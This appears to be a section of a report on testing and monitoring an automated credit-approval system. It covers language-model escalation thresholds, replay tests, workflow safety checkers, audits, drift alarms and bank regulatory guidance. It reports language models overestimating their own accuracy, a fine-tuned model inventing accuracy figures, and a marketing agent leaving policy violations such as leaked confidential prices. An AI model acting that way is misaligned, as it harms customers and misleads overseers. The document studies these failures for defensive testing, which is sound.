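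The test covered only 18 monthly decisions, and Dixon had to infer the states from later share prices because nobody can observe them directly. The test therefore shows how to use the framework but gives little evidence that the system works. A supplier can test its system more reliably, because insolvencies and unpaid invoices eventually reveal many customers' true condition.

### Testing a language model's escalation threshold

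If a language model chooses the action, the supplier has to test that choice as well as b. In DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju's tests, eight language models predicted recorded human decisions in four main areas: whether guests kept hotel bookings, whether a lender approved loans, whether readers found comments toxic, and which of two films a user preferred.

In each test, the language model first read a case and predicted the human decision. It also received a hint from a simple statistical model, for example that the lender had approved 91% of applicants with credit scores above 700. It then saw its own prediction and chose whether to act on it or escalate. To find each threshold, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju fitted a straight line to the escalation rates at different levels of accuracy and took the accuracy at which the line crossed 50%.

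| Language model | Accuracy below which it usually escalates |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Above 100% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | Above 100% |

A threshold above 100% means that, according to the fitted line, the language model would escalate most cases even if its predictions were always right. A company could therefore get very different escalation rates from the same information, depending on which language model it bought.

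To infer each language model's estimate of its own accuracy, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju removed the hint, measured how often the model escalated, and found the stated accuracy that had produced the same escalation rate. In 66% of the 304 combinations of language model and type of case, this estimate was too high. GPT-5-mini seemed well calibrated on average, with an estimated accuracy of 80% and an actual accuracy of 78%. But its estimate was 38 percentage points too low on one group of loans and 27 points too high on one group of comments, and these errors cancelled out in the average.

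They also tried to correct the thresholds by stating in the prompt that a wrong action costs four times as much as an escalation, and by letting the language models reason for longer. The table shows how often two of the models then chose correctly between acting and escalating.

| Prompt | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| With the costs | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| With more reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
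| With both | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Stating the costs hardly helped Qwen3.5-9B unless it could also reason about them. Reasoning alone didn't help either, because it made the model escalate less often.

Further training (fine-tuning) on worked examples raised Qwen3.5-9B's score to 98–100%, even for the film recommendations, which the examples didn't cover. The examples showed it how to take the accuracy from the hint, calculate the expected cost of an error and compare it with the cost of escalating.

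Without the hint, the fine-tuned model made up an accuracy, usually between 75% and 85%, and its score fell to about 84%. When an error cost four times as much as an escalation, the score was 48% to 68%. The correct threshold at that cost is 75%, so the made-up figures usually led the model to act. The training therefore taught it to do the calculation correctly but not to judge how reliable its predictions were. For the supplier, that judgement has to come from b.

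The loan test also measured agreement with a lender's past decisions, not whether borrowers repaid. Newer language models may behave differently from these eight, so a company should test the one it plans to use and repeat the test after each update. The supplier could show the model the same order many times with different values of b and find the values at which it switches between approving, escalating and declining, which should be close to 2.4% and 30.6%.

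### Replaying past cases

In a replay, the system goes through old orders by date and receives only the data that staff had at the time. The supplier should estimate the probabilities from earlier years and replay orders from later years, because testing on the same data would make the system look too accurate. For each customer who later failed, the supplier can count how many orders the system would have approved after the distress began. It can also measure the time between b first rising above 2.4% and the failure.

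If the system includes a language model, the supplier should run the replay several times. *When Should Enterprise Policy Decisions Be Learned* (Han, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tested a Korean language model that chooses among seven business actions, including escalating to a human. When the model reasoned first and wrote out its decision, restarting it changed 3.00% of its choices. When it picked an action immediately, without reasoning, only 0.29% changed. Both methods were right about 94% of the time on 2,800 cases similar to the model's training data. At a rate of 3%, 30 of the supplier's 1,000 orders would get a different action for reasons unrelated to the customer.

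But the faster method did much worse with unfamiliar rules. On 300 new cases, reasoning raised the share of correct actions by 17.3 percentage points when the model answered in the short form. A replay limited to familiar cases would have missed this difference. The supplier should therefore include in its replay customers from any new country or industry where it plans to sell.

Han and colleagues also included pairs of nearly identical cases. In 30 pairs, one changed fact made a different action correct. In another 15, only the dialect changed, so the action should have stayed the same. The supplier can build similar pairs from its own files. Adding a second late payment should change the action from escalating to declining, while rewording a customer's email should not change it. The pairs need checking too, because in the group that included the dialect pairs, a simple program that read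 only the customer's request, without the rules, chose the right action 73.3% of the time.

A simulation can test longer sequences of decisions, and the tester knows the true state throughout. In *Can LLM Agents Be CFOs?* (Han, Qian and colleagues, 2026), language models ran the finances of a simulated company for up to 132 months and could see its condition only through a limited number of enquiries. The company stayed solvent to the end in only 16% of runs across eleven models. This suggests that good performance on single decisions is weak evidence of good performance over several years. The models couldn't escalate, so the result doesn't show when they would ask for help.

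### Running beside the existing process

Next, the supplier can give the system live orders and record what it would do, while staff continue to make the decisions. This can reveal problems that don't appear in old records, such as a bureau report that arrives a day after the order. Disagreements between the system and staff are more informative than agreements, since when they agree, both may have overlooked the same risk. If the system would have approved an order that staff refused, a second reviewer can examine the file without knowing who decided what.

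The test needs to last long enough for invoices to fall due and for some customers to fail. Even then, it can't show how reviewers will behave once they see the system's recommendations.

Testing should also cover whole workflows, not just single steps. *LatentRiskBench* pairs each risky workflow in its core set with a harmless one that ends in the same action. In one example, an agent sends an order notification to a customer. This is harmless if the message goes to the verified contact, but it discloses private data if an earlier step selected someone else. A checker that was given only the final action detected 9% of the violations, while one that reconstructed the state of the workflow detected 96%.

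A set of rules that read the earlier steps without reconstructing the state missed 92% of these violations, and the best existing safeguard in the comparison missed 39%. The gap between 9% and 96% exists partly because the researchers deliberately wrote cases whose final action looked harmless.

The state-based checker also flagged 6% of the harmless workflows. If 10 of 1,000 workflows contained a violation, it would raise about 69 flags, and only about one in seven would be correct. A company would need staff or a second test to check these flags.

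The researchers then examined four weeks of records from a real marketing agent without blocking any of its actions. In 61% of risky workflows, a violation remained that existing controls had not removed. For example, a draft email might contain confidential prices but not yet have gone out. The agent still seemed safe by the usual measures, because it completed 92% of tasks and only 8% of outcomes broke a policy. The researchers checked each flagged violation by repeating the action in an isolated copy of the system to see whether it broke a rule.

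For the supplier, the state of the workflow should include the customer's total unpaid balance. Five orders from one customer may each justify approval at b = 2%, but if the customer fails, the supplier loses 90,000 instead of 18,000. A test of single orders would not show the larger loss.

### Random audits of approvals

After launch, the supplier should pick some automatic approvals at random and examine them thoroughly. Checking only the riskiest approvals would miss the confident errors, because those customers have a low b. Unpaid invoices will eventually reveal many of these errors, but an audit can find them sooner and may uncover the cause, such as a bureau alert that never reached the system.

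As shown earlier, the supplier can barely distinguish a 1% share of distressed customers from a 3% share using ordinary reviews, so an audit needs stronger evidence, such as recent bank statements and accounts. If each audit cost 400 (an invented figure), ten a week would cost 4,000, or about 0.2% of the weekly batch's value. The supplier can do the audits after shipping the goods, so they don't delay or block sound orders.

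Suppose the supplier audits 100 approvals that the system rated at 1% and finds four distressed customers. If the ratings were right, the chance of finding four or more would be only about 2%. If the supplier found none, the true share could still be as high as 3%, which is above the cut-off. The supplier would need about 124 audits with no distressed customers to be 95% confident that the true share is below 2.4%.

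The supplier can audit a larger share of the orders near the cut-off, where errors are more likely to change the action, as long as it weights the audited orders to correct for this in the totals. If it audits 1% of orders with b below 1% and 10% of orders with b between 1% and 2.4%, each audited order counts as 100 orders in the first group and 10 in the second.

### Drift alarms

A well-tested system can become inaccurate when customers, signals or software change. The supplier can notice this sooner than by waiting for customers to fail, because the filter also predicts how often each signal should appear. For a customer whose b was 3% last month, it predicts a 12.3% chance of paying late this month. Among 1,000 such customers, the supplier should expect about 123 late payments, though the number would usually vary by chance between about 103 and 144. If 160 pay late, something has probably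 changed.

Smaller changes take longer to detect. If a recession raises the monthly chance of distress from 2% to 6%, the expected number of late payments rises to only 143 in the first month. The alarm should therefore add up the excess over several months instead of testing each month separately. The range above also assumes that customers pay late independently. A bank holiday or a postal strike can delay hundreds of payments at once, so somebody has to find the cause of an alarm before changing the model.

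The escalation rate needs alarms for both rises and falls, since a sudden fall can mean that the system has stopped detecting distress. If the system uses a language model, another alarm should cover that. Dixon points out that an update can change the model's beliefs even when the data stay the same. The supplier can keep a fixed set of old files and rerun them after every update. If restarting the old version changes 3% of decisions, only a clearly larger share suggests that the update is responsible.

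The supplier should decide in advance what happens when an alarm goes off. For example, if the system might be reporting half the true risk, the supplier can temporarily lower the first cut-off from 2.4% to 1.2%. This sends more orders to reviewers, so the supplier also needs a plan for the extra work.

### Policies that allow for wrong probabilities

Testing never removes all doubt about the model. Saghafian (2015), in *Ambiguous Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, therefore extends the POMDP to a set of possible models. Each action gets the score

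α × (value under the worst model) + (1 − α) × (value under the best model),

where α is a level of pessimism between 0 and 1. At 1, this is the worst-case rule, which Saghafian considers too cautious for many decisions. At 0, it considers only the best case.

Suppose a customer's b is 1% under one model and 5% under another. Approving is worth 1,800 under the first and 1,000 under the second, while escalating is worth 1,596 and 1,380. A fully optimistic supplier would approve and a fully pessimistic one would escalate. The supplier switches from approving to escalating when α rises above about 0.35.

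Saghafian proves a limit on how much worse this approach can perform than one that knows the true model. In a numerical example, a middle level of pessimism worked better than either extreme. But the method is harder to compute than an ordinary POMDP, because the value function isn't always convex when the model is uncertain, and the usual solvers then work only under extra conditions. The method also isn't designed to identify which model is right, so it can't replace the tests.

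Often the doubt doesn't affect the decision. In the earlier example with five new cases of distress in 500 customer-months, the monthly chance of distress could be anywhere from 0.3% to 2.3%. If a customer starts the month at 3% and then pays on time, b is between 1.4% and 2.3%, and the supplier should approve the order either way. It can save its most careful estimates for customers whose possible values of b lie on both sides of a cut-off.

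### What American bank regulators expect

American banks have long tested their models, but the current guidance doesn't impose specific tests. The three main federal bank regulators issued it on 17 April 2026 to replace their 2011 guidance. *Model Risk Management* (2026), from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, describes the guidance as a set of principles without enforceable standards. Supervisors will not criticize banks for failing to follow it.

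The principles cover how banks develop, test and use models, and how they assign responsibility for them. Validation should examine whether a model's design makes sense and compare its results with actual outcomes, and monitoring should continue while the model is in use. The guidance also covers models that banks buy from other companies. The regulators expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, though smaller banks that rely heavily on complex models may also need it.

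The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) replaced the 2011 guidance, known as SR 11-7, in April 2026. Older advice on testing AI systems may still cite SR 11-7, and so does Dixon's paper from June 2026.

The new guidance defines a model as a complex quantitative method that uses statistical, economic or financial theory. This excludes simple arithmetic and fixed rules that aren't based on such theory. The guidance also excludes generative AI, such as language models, and AI agents, because the regulators consider them new and fast-changing. Other AI models remain covered, according to *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach*, a summary by the consultancy Patomak.

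If a bank used the supplier's system, the guidance would therefore probably cover the Bayes filter but not a fixed approval limit or a language model that reads customers' emails. In April, the regulators planned to ask for information about banks' use of AI, including language models and agents. The guidance doesn't apply to the supplier, which isn't a bank, but comparing beliefs with outcomes and monitoring them over time would be just as useful to it.
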